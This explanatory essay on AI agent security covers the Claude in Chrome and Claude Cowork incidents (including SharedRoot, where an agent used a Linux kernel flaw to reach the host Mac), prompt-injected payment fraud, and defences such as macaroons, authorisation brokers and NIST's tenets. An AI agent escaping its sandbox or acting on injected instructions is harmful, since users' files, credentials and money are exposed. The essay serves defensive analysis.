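An agent's reach is also a weak reason to call its design flawed, because people install agents for that reach. A serious bug in a mail program can expose every message, and one in an operating system can expose the whole computer. People expect the makers to fix such bugs, and don't usually conclude that mail programs should stop reading mail. Similarly, when attackers could insert commands into database queries, web developers adopted safer ways to write the queries and kept using databases.

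Calling every vulnerability a design flaw can slow repairs. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks from about ten days in July under a headline that attributes them to the same flaw. They include a forged click in a browser extension and a poisoned memory. Checking whether a person made a click does not prevent memory poisoning, so the shared label gives developers little help. A maker could also use the label to justify postponing repairs, on the grounds that the problem needs a complete redesign.

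### Why another path keeps appearing

The objection is largely right, particularly about how attackers get in, but it is weaker on what happens after a patch. Claude in Chrome is the best example, because researchers reported five ways to control it or use its access: ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed, the bypass of the ClaudeBleed patch, Manifold's forged clicks and BragJack.

Each of the five findings needed its own fix. In four of them, the extension treated activity on a claude.ai page as coming from the user, and in all five it had access to the same logged-in accounts. A patch that blocks one kind of message leaves that assumption and that access in place, so other researchers have a good idea where to look for more flaws.

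Repeated vulnerability findings do not prove a design flaw. Popular software attracts more researchers, and browsers have needed security patches for decades without anyone abandoning their basic design. The patches that followed ClaudeBleed also did some good by limiting what a web page could make Claude do.

But prompt injection differs from a bug in a mail program, because exploiting the bug means making the program do something its designers ruled out. The fraudster only has to send an email, which the assistant is supposed to read. Safer database queries prevented injection because developers could put the customer's text where the database would never treat it as a command. A model can learn to resist hostile text, but it still has to interpret that text to summarise it.

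The engineer's approach is therefore right for the skipped check and the forged click. It is not enough when the agent has to read text from outsiders or when the maker keeps accepting weak evidence of what the user wants. In those cases, the maker should expect attackers to find another path and decide in advance how much that path may expose.

### How a vulnerability gets a record

The CWE describes types of error, while the CVE catalogue records individual vulnerabilities. A CVE record normally identifies a product and the affected versions, so an administrator can check whether an installed copy needs an update. Many software makers, including the developers of the Linux kernel, can assign CVE numbers for their own products.

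This works well for a bug like OpenClaw's, which was fixed in version 2026.2.25, but less well when the maker considers the behaviour intended. There may then be no faulty version, no fixed version and no agreement that a vulnerability exists.

Bounty programmes pay researchers for reports within a published scope. They may mark a report as a duplicate, reject it as outside the scope, or close it as "informative", meaning useful but not requiring a fix. These rules sensibly prevent researchers from demanding payment for demonstrating expected behaviour, such as a file manager deleting files. But they also let the product's maker decide where its responsibility ends, and a report that falls outside the rules can still describe a real danger to users.

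### Claude Cowork and SharedRoot

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI published an attack on Cowork called SharedRoot. On a Mac, the local version of Cowork runs its code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own Linux system. The user chooses which folders Claude may access, and the VM should keep Claude away from everything else, even if a hostile document takes control of Claude.

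In Accomplish's account, reported in The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), its researchers connected one folder and sent Claude a short message. The agent used a known flaw in the VM's Linux kernel to become root, the administrator of the simulated computer. Cowork had given the VM read and write access to the Mac's entire file system, so the agent, as root, could reach any file available to the user's account, including stored credentials, without an approval prompt.

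Two trust decisions failed here. A bug in the Linux kernel let an ordinary program change data it had no right to change. Cowork had relied on the separation between ordinary programs and root to protect the whole Mac, although the task needed access to only one folder.

Anthropic closed the report as informative, reasoning that the attack depended on a Linux vulnerability, not one in Cowork, and that adopting the Linux fix would resolve the issue (Mynavi News, *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能*, 2026). The fix would stop the demonstrated attack, but Oren Yomtov of Accomplish replies that similar bugs regularly appear in the same part of Linux, so the next one would reopen the route to the Mac.

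Anthropic's own description of Cowork weakens its position. Anthropic writes that the VM receives the user's chosen folder and a folder of Claude settings, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". It also says that two of the VM's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent became root. In Accomplish's test, becoming root was enough to reach the rest of the Mac.

Connecting the whole file system was an implementation bug in Cowork if the published description reflects the intended design, and a design flaw if Anthropic intended the connection. Either way, Anthropic could remove the connection without waiting for a Linux kernel patch, and such a patch would not remove it. The description covers Cowork's first version, and Anthropic may have changed the file connection later.

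SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) reports no confirmed use of the attack by criminals and notes that Accomplish demonstrated it on its own Mac. Accomplish's estimate that about 500,000 Mac users ran local sessions counts people potentially exposed, not victims.

SharedRoot has no CVE number of its own, but the kernel flaw has one. The Linux developers rate the kernel flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, while Ubuntu and Red Hat, which distribute versions of Linux, rate it at 6.7. These scores don't measure the access that Cowork's file connection added. Administrators have no published range of vulnerable Claude Desktop versions to check, because SOCRadar describes the scope as architectural.

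According to The Hacker News, Anthropic did not issue a fix in response to the report, but the latest version of Cowork avoids the attack by running in the cloud by default. Users who run it locally remain exposed. Anthropic says on its help page that local execution is still available for existing desktop installations.

### Attackers who are already inside

Anthropic had a better argument in an earlier dispute over Cowork on Windows. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin found a way to run commands as root in Cowork's VM and turn off its network restrictions. A Windows service passed commands to the VM if they came from a program with Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin loaded its own code into a genuine Anthropic program, so the service accepted the code's commands.

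The signature showed who had made the program, but not who had written all the code running inside it. ClaudeBleed involved a similar mistake about a web page. The service also relied on the connecting program to stay within its own session, contrary to the IEEE group's advice never to assume that software on a user's computer is trustworthy.

Armadin reported the attack on 20 March. Four days later, Anthropic replied that it didn't qualify as a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the computer. Such an attacker can often read the user's files and connect to the internet without entering the VM, so the extra harm may be small, though not necessarily zero. Anthropic acknowledges that security software on the computer can't see inside the VM, which could help an attacker hide there.

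This reply would not address SharedRoot, in which Accomplish started inside the VM and escaped from it. Armadin had started on the user's computer and broken into the VM. A VM exists to protect the computer from the code inside it, so an escape defeats its main purpose.

There is a similar disagreement over whether a maker should contain local Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. Anthropic moved them out of Cowork's VM because they were hard to audit there, broke when the VM changed, and sometimes needed to work with other programs on the computer. It treats them like any software a user might install and leaves companies to decide which ones to allow. A researcher who showed that a local MCP server could read files outside the chosen folder might therefore be describing the intended design.

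That is a defensible choice for a server that has to operate a local database. But local servers often have broad access to the machine, so a user who relies on the folder limit may misunderstand what it covers. Remote servers have a similar problem because MCP makes authorisation optional. The open server that Zhou and colleagues found could follow the specification and still expose its customer records. MCP's authors can reasonably hold the operator responsible, but that would not make the customers any safer.

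### Testing and patching

Testers can check a bug fix by repeating the original attack and confirming that it now fails. To test a design, they assume that an attacker already controls one component and list what the attacker can do from there, which is the component's blast radius. A tester with root access to Cowork's VM could have found the Mac's file system without knowing of any kernel bug. To test for Armadin's attack, the tester would start with a hostile program that had passed the signature check.

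A model's behaviour needs repeated tests, because one refusal is little evidence that the model will refuse again. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5% to 6% of the time with 100 attempts that adapted to earlier results. Testing each attack only once would therefore have understated a persistent attacker's success rate by a factor of at least 50.

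Users should install patches even when the larger problem is in the design, because an attacker still needs a way in. The maker should then ask what the next attacker could reach. Accomplish recommends sharing only the folders the user connected, or at least making the wider file system read-only. Read-only access would prevent changes to the Mac, but an attacker could still steal credentials, so sharing fewer folders is the better fix. An attacker with root access to the VM would then find little beyond the files the user had already shared with Claude.

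Moving Cowork to the cloud also protects the Mac from SharedRoot, but it requires the user to trust Anthropic's servers, which then run the agent and save her sessions and files to her Claude account. A company that chose local execution to keep documents on its own machines may not want this.

### Disclosure and responsibility

For a bug, users may need only the version number and the fix, but for a flaw they need to know which assumption failed and which other features rely on it. Weizman provided this information for ThisBash, though naming the other features before a fix exists may also help attackers.

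A report closed as informative may never lead to an advisory, so users have to learn about the risk from researchers or the press. Makers could publish why they closed the report and under what conditions users remain exposed. They could also state what each product should keep separate. Anthropic's description of Cowork's VM is useful because outsiders can compare Accomplish's findings with it.

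Each party should be responsible for the parts of the system it can change. The Linux developers are responsible for their kernel bug, and Anthropic is responsible for how much of the Mac an attacker could reach through the next one. Employers can decide whether their staff need Cowork, and Armadin advises companies that don't need it to uninstall Claude Desktop. An employee can choose which folder to connect, but she can't be expected to protect her other files from a connection that the folder menu didn't show.

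## Enforcing permissions outside the model

A design can be tested by assuming that the model itself is hostile. Dantuluri and Sundi turn this into a standard they call the untrusted-model property. Even if an attacker dictates everything the model writes, including every tool call, the agent must be unable to exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. A stolen credential must not work from another program, and every privileged action must leave a record of the delegation chain that authorized it.

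The standard doesn't consider how well a model resists hostile text, so it treats an assistant that obeys one hostile message in a hundred the same as one that obeys them all. Training a model to resist still reduces the number of attacks that reach the next check. But the model can't decide what the agent may do, because an attacker who controls the model would also control that decision. Dantuluri and Sundi start from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that agents may always be vulnerable to prompt injection.

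Large suppliers now give similar advice. AWS tells customers to start with deterministic controls, which always give the same answer to the same request, outside the agent's reasoning. OpenAI advises companies that their authorisation controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a deterministic policy layer was among the most common requests in the filings to NIST. This wide agreement on the principle is little evidence of how well any product implements it.

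### One payment request, step by step

The check happens at a policy enforcement point between the agent and its tools. Every tool call has to pass through it. If the finance agent also had the payment service's key in a file it could read, an attacker could use the key directly and skip the check.

Suppose the company puts an enforcement point in front of its payment service. The employee has let her assistant use the finance agent to pay regular suppliers on Fridays, up to $500 a payment. One Friday the fraudster's email arrives, and the finance agent tries to pay $8,400 to a new account. Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, time and session, and evidence of where the content came from. The enforcement point could use these details as follows.

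1. **Identity.** It verifies which program is calling. This is the real finance agent, so the request passes.
2. **Delegated scope.** It checks that the job's token is genuine, current and not cancelled, and that no handover widened it. The token leads back to the employee and covers payments, so the request passes again.
3. **Arguments.** It compares the amount and account number with the limits in the token. The amount is too high and the account is not a registered supplier's, so the request fails.
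4. **Origin.** If the runtime labelled the account number as text from an outsider's email, the enforcement point can count that against the request as well.
5. **Decision.** It refuses the payment, and the payment service never receives the call.
6. **Log.** It records the chain, the values and the rule that failed, in a form that reveals later tampering.

None of the three agent frameworks that Mellafe Zuvic examined included the third step by default.

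Refusing an action outright is sometimes the wrong response. Tallam lists six other outcomes: pausing the action, escalating it to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the call, deferring it until some condition holds, and rolling back an effect. If a registered supplier sends a bill for $510, asking the employee makes more sense than rejecting it. Modifying the call is riskier, because an enforcement point that quietly cut the payment to $500 would underpay the supplier.

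The enforcement point also has to be able to interpret the request. A payment call includes the payee and amount, while a request to run a Python script may show only the script's name. But a script that pays someone eventually has to call the payment service, so a check there can still catch the payment. @IT reports that NIST points to several standards for this work. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request detailed permissions, Transaction Tokens carry the authorisation context along a chain of calls, and AuthZEN provides a common way to consult an outside policy service.

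### Why a macaroon can only get narrower

The second step needs a token whose limits the finance agent can't remove. In 2014, Birgisson and colleagues proposed such a token, called a macaroon, as a variation on the browser cookie. It carries a list of restrictions, called caveats, and a signature that depends on all of them.

The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code. Someone who has only the message and the code can't work out the key. The service that issues the macaroon starts with its own secret key K:

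sig₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Each caveat then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

sigᵢ = HMAC(sigᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

In the Friday example, the payment service issues a macaroon for paying bills. The company adds caveat₁, "registered suppliers only", and gives the result to the assistant. The assistant adds caveat₂, "at most $500", and passes the finance agent the identifier, both caveats and sig₂, but not sig₁.

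The finance agent can restrict the macaroon further without first contacting the payment service, which is useful when a task passes quickly through many agents. To add "before 8 a.m.", it calculates sig₃ using sig₂ as the key.

To remove the $500 limit, it would have to present a macaroon with only the first caveat and the matching signature, sig₁. It has sig₂ and can't reverse the HMAC to find sig₁. If it deletes the words "at most $500" and still presents sig₂, the payment service recalculates the signature from K and the remaining caveat and gets sig₁, which doesn't match sig₂. Changing $500 to $5,000 fails for the same reason. It can add a new caveat that says "at most $5,000", but the $500 limit would still apply because a payment must satisfy every caveat.

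This protection depends on what each agent received. The assistant still has sig₁, so an attacker who controls the assistant can use the wider macaroon. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless something ties it to its holder, and anyone who learns K can issue new ones. The service must reject any macaroon containing a caveat it can't interpret, because otherwise a misspelt restriction would have no effect.

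### The broker experiment

Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorisation broker that uses the same kind of signature. Agents can't narrow a token themselves, as they could with a plain macaroon. Instead, the broker issues a new token at each handover, with fewer permissions and a short lifetime, and ties it to the program that receives it. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the signature, the caller's identity, the restrictions and whether anyone has revoked the token. The broker is about 160 lines of Python.

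The designers attacked their own system in 11 ways, for example by forging tokens, deleting restrictions and delegating a token the attacker did not hold. All 11 attacks failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as it should with any sound signature scheme.

The main experiment measured how many actions an attacker could take through a compromised sub-agent. The simulated company had 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. In each of 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, one agent delegated a small task to another, which the attacker then controlled. When all agents shared one bearer token, the attacker could always take all 8,100 actions. With the broker, the attacker could take exactly the actions the task required, an average of 1.5.

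Both numbers follow closely from the setup, because the shared token covered everything and the broker's tokens covered one or two actions. The count mostly confirms that the code enforced those limits correctly, which is worth testing because access-control code often has mistakes. But the test doesn't show how many actions a real sub-agent needs, or whether a busy company would define each task so precisely. If the company's tokens covered 300 actions on average, the attacker would reach about 300.

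Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge that the size of the reduction, from 8,100 exposed actions to 1.5, depends on the simulated company. They consider it more important that the number exposed under the broker doesn't grow with the company. If the company doubled its tools, a shared token would expose 16,200 actions, but the broker would still expose 1.5 because the sub-agent's task would be no larger. This is a better argument for the design than the size of the reduction.

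The test did not use a live model or connect to any of the agent frameworks they had criticised. They have not released the code, so nobody else can rerun the test. Their employer sells a product based on the same principles. They also report that the broker blocks confused deputy attacks, but it checks only the token and the token's limits, so it can block an attack only when the attacker wants something outside those limits.

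The speed results are easier to accept. One decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop and issuing a new token about 5.4, while a model usually takes hundreds of milliseconds or more to choose an action. A hundred decisions would add roughly a quarter of a millisecond. A broker on another machine would add network delays, but Tallam also measured single-digit microseconds for a separate policy engine, so the calculation itself is clearly fast. By comparison, the model that screens content for hostile text in a commercial product from Dantuluri and Sundi's employer takes about 190 milliseconds per request. They expect the main burden of a broker to be running it and the identity system it relies on.

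### A compromised reviewer in a four-agent pipeline

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a similar boundary in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, with a working model behind some of the agents. Their pipeline had a Supervisor that passed tasks along in a fixed order, a Researcher that retrieved information, a Validator that approved or rejected the task, and an Executor that acted. The Executor could change a real database of headers from 1,000 emails from the energy company Enron. They ran 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times each.

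Before acting, the Executor could require both a signed, single-use token for that specific task and approval from a "policy oracle". The oracle was a program that checked the proposed action against a written policy without reading the Validator's reasons or the retrieved documents.

In the first attack, a hostile routine replaced the Validator, approved everything and held the secret key for signing tokens. Safin and colleagues measured the result with two rates:

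Judgment Bypass Rate = unsafe tasks under attack where the attacker bypassed the review / all unsafe tasks under attack

Unsafe Action Rate = unsafe tasks that reached execution / all unsafe tasks

The Judgment Bypass Rate was 100% by design, because the hostile routine never reviewed anything. The Unsafe Action Rate was also 100% without the two checks, but zero with both. Reporting only the Unsafe Action Rate would have hidden that the attacker still controlled the Validator and could try again by other means.

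They then removed the checks one at a time, a method called ablation, in a single run of the 60 tasks per condition.

| Checks in force | Unsafe tasks that reached execution |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy oracle only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token made no difference here because the attacker could sign a valid one. It might have stopped an attacker without the key, but the researchers did not test that case. A signature shows that someone with the key approved the action, and the policy determines whether anyone may approve it.

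The policy in these runs matched the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe tasks, so a score of zero shows only that the oracle applied the labels correctly. The researchers therefore wrote a second policy that listed the resources each type of action could use and did not refer to the labels. It gave the same result, but the same group wrote the tasks and both policies, and a company's policy would have gaps that this group had no reason to include.

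The second attack hid a false approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. It never caused an unsafe action, even without the two checks, because the Validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But the Validator was so strict that it also blocked 49.1% of the safe tasks. The policy oracle could not reverse these rejections because it can only refuse actions that the Validator has approved.

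Safin and colleagues dealt with the problem by adding an Observer, another call to the same model, which removed claims of earlier approval before the Validator saw them. On safe tasks, the pipeline wrongly blocked 53 of 108 runs (49.1%) without the Observer and 8 (7.4%) with it, and completed the rest. The improvement came entirely from the Observer, not from the authorisation checks.

With the Observer removing the conspicuous claim, the Validator also approved 3 of 72 unsafe tasks, up from none, and the oracle stopped all three. The two kinds of defence worked together, as the model-based filter made the pipeline useful and the oracle caught the model's mistakes. But the false approvals were easy to recognise, and the researchers warn that a more careful attacker might get past the Observer. They also tested only one model, and the rate of wrongly blocked tasks without the Observer varied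 a lot between runs.

### Harm within the permitted scope

An attacker who can't exceed the delegated authority can still use it. If the fraudster asks for $480 and the permission covers any account, the payment passes every step of the check, and the log will show an authorised payment by an authorised agent. According to the Technology Policy Institute, Anthropic and Microsoft argued in their filings to NIST that the US government's existing definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

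Tighter limits on the permission's arguments help in this example. Allowing payments only to registered suppliers stops the fraudster, as long as the agent can't change the register. It doesn't help if a real supplier sends an inflated bill, and some permissions, such as replying to customers, are hard to limit precisely.

Other designs limit what an agent can do during a particular task. Progent, by Shi and colleagues (2025), sets a policy for an agent's tool calls and enforces it outside the model. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the set of permitted actions can shrink during a task but can't grow without the user's explicit approval. For the morning summary, the policy could allow the assistant only to search and read mail. If an invoice then led the model to request a payment, the employee would have to approve a wider policy for the payment to go through, which brings back the risk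 that she clicks without reading.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) creates a plan from the user's request before the agent processes untrusted text. The request "summarise this morning's invoices" becomes a three-step plan to find the messages, summarise them and show the result. Text in an email can change the summary but can't add a fourth step that pays someone. CaMeL also labels data to control how later steps may use it.

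The labels matter when the user does want a payment. If the employee asks the assistant to pay today's invoices, the plan has to include a payment, so the fraudster only needs to change the account number. A rule that forbids account numbers from email in payment calls would stop this, but someone has to write that rule and supply the numbers from a more trustworthy source. PAuth (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by letting the server verify that a value in the call was legitimately produced for the user's task.

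Dantuluri and Sundi argue that these systems and the broker do different jobs. A policy engine can apply its rules correctly and still approve a call made with a stolen or overly broad token, and a valid, narrowly scoped token doesn't stop an agent from submitting an attacker's account number.

### Permitted steps that add up to harm

If the permission allows payments of up to $500 to an account that the fraudster controls, the fraudster can collect the $8,400 in 17 payments of just over $494. An enforcement point that checks one call at a time will approve all 17, because each one is within the limit. A rule that applied to the whole series would have refused it.

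The enforcement point can catch this if it keeps a running total. With B as the day's budget, it allows a new payment aₙ only if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ B

With a budget of $1,000, the third payment fails because it would raise the total to about $1,482. The enforcement point also has to check and update the total in one operation. Otherwise, several agents could submit payments at once, and each would be checked against the old total. The total should also be tracked under the employee's original permission. If every sub-agent had its own $1,000 budget, the fraudster could exceed the limit by using several of them.

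Spending is easy to limit across several requests because the amounts can be added up. Other combinations of actions are harder to check. Tallam considers an agent that reads confidential material and later sends a message outside the company. The agent may have permission for each action, but together they can amount to data theft. Common policy engines evaluate each request separately by design, so they can't detect the connection. Tallam's design keeps a record of the session and can block the message because of what the agent read earlier.

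Such a rule can easily block ordinary work. An assistant that reads a customer's record to answer her question has to send the answer outside the company. A more exact rule would let her data go only to her address, but the system would then have to track each piece of data through the model. If the model paraphrased the record or mixed it with another, a cautious system would have to treat the whole reply as confidential.

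An attacker can also spread the steps over time. The assistant might save a client's details to memory on Monday and email them on Tuesday, in a new session with an empty record. Tuesday's check would work only if the label stayed with the details in memory.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on combined actions ("aggregation bounds") and enforcement while the agent is running as the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

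### Effects that outlast the permission

Short-lived permissions limit when an agent can act, but many actions have effects that continue after the permission expires. Suppose the assistant gets access to mail settings for ten minutes, and a hostile message leads it to create a rule that forwards every invoice to a stranger. The mail service keeps applying the rule after the permission expires, because the rule no longer depends on the assistant. Public links to files, new user accounts and scheduled jobs can outlast a permission in the same way. In AgentForger, the attacker needed only one click from the victim, and the agent created by the attack kept running.

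The system can treat permission to create lasting access as separate from, and more serious than, permission for a single action. It can also record the permission used to create each rule, link or job, and make that item expire with the permission unless someone renews it. Neither remedy works for every effect. The employee wants a paid bill to stay paid and a finished report to stay on the server, so the system can't undo everything when the ten minutes are over.

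Authority can also be revoked between the check and the action. At 7:05 the finance agent schedules a payment for 5 p.m. At 7:10 the employee notices the fraud and cancels the agent's authority. If the payment service checked that authority only when it accepted the request, the money still leaves at 5 p.m. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about reusing an old check applies to this delay.

A service can avoid this by checking again at the moment when the effect becomes final, which is called commit-time authorisation. If t₁ is the time of the request and t₂ the time of the payment, the agent needs authority at both:

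authorised(action, t₁) and authorised(action, t₂)

The second check should use the current permissions, budget and account details, not a copy from the morning. It prevents the 5 p.m. payment, but it may also cancel payments the company wants, for example if the employee changes jobs at noon and loses her payment rights. The company would then need a way to transfer her scheduled payments to someone else.

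Tallam includes rollback among the possible responses, and a company can delete a forwarding rule or restore an old version of a file. But some effects can't be reversed, such as a stranger reading an email, so only a decision made before the call can prevent them.

### NIST's ten tenets

NIST combined many of these ideas in ten design tenets, which Booth and colleagues published on 27 October 2026. According to Biometric Update's summary, the tenets require every agent to have its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access must be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people must be involved in higher-stakes actions. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a tamper-evident record that the agent can't alter.

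According to NIST, "guardrails alone are insufficient" and the tenets have to work together. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires four of them: delegation, least privilege, a policy separate from the agent, and deterministic decisions. In the invoice case, delegation shows the payment service that the job began with a request for a summary. Least privilege keeps payment rights away from a job that doesn't need them. The separate policy and deterministic decisions prevent the finance agent's model from making an exception because the email sounded urgent.

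The tenets leave much of the hard work to whoever applies them. A company can give every agent an identity and a short-lived permission and still have no rule against 17 payments of $494. NIST also admits that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads identity work in NIST's cybersecurity division, said standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when the agency starts this kind of project (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, 2026). Most respondents to NIST's request for comments preferred to extend existing standards, though some wanted a new approach. NIST plans to test the tenets with commercial products and publish a guide with example systems.

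### What the restrictions cost

Every narrow permission will sometimes stop the agent from doing what its user wants. Assume that a policy wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate tool calls and that a task takes 20 calls. If the refusals are independent, the chance that the task finishes without one is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

so almost one task in five would run into a wrong refusal. The policy would have to be wrong in only about one call in 2,000 to bring this down to 1% of tasks. Long tasks are where agents save the most work, and also where a slightly wrong policy does the most harm.

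Isolation has a similar drawback. For agents that run on the user's own computer, @IT reports that NIST suggests hardened environments and strict containers, which limit the files and programs an agent can reach. An assistant that can see only the invoice folder can't open the contract that explains a price increase if it is in another folder. The employee has to copy the contract over or share the second folder, and after a few times she may share the whole disk. Anthropic gave up some isolation when it moved local tool servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because they kept breaking there.

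The main burden on companies is engineering time. Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised* (2026) reports a survey by Okta, which sells identity systems. Only 22.1% of the North American organisations running or building agents were progressing as fast as they intended. Respondents blamed a shortage of engineers and identity systems that can't support agent access. Engineering teams spent roughly 14% of their time on customer sign-in and permissions, but that figure isn't limited to work on agents. Okta also found that companies relying entirely on an outside identity platform were more likely to keep to schedule, a result that favours its own business. Help Net Security notes that the survey doesn't show the platform was the cause.

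The same survey suggests that customers would accept some restrictions. Only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions or handle routine tasks for them, but for most uses more than half were willing if they could approve or undo the action. Requiring approval for every action would bring back the problem of approval fatigue, which Galluzzo also warns about. An undo option takes less effort, since the user has to respond only when something is wrong. A bank could hold each payment to a new account for a day and let the customer cancel it, though this would also delay payments to genuine new suppliers.
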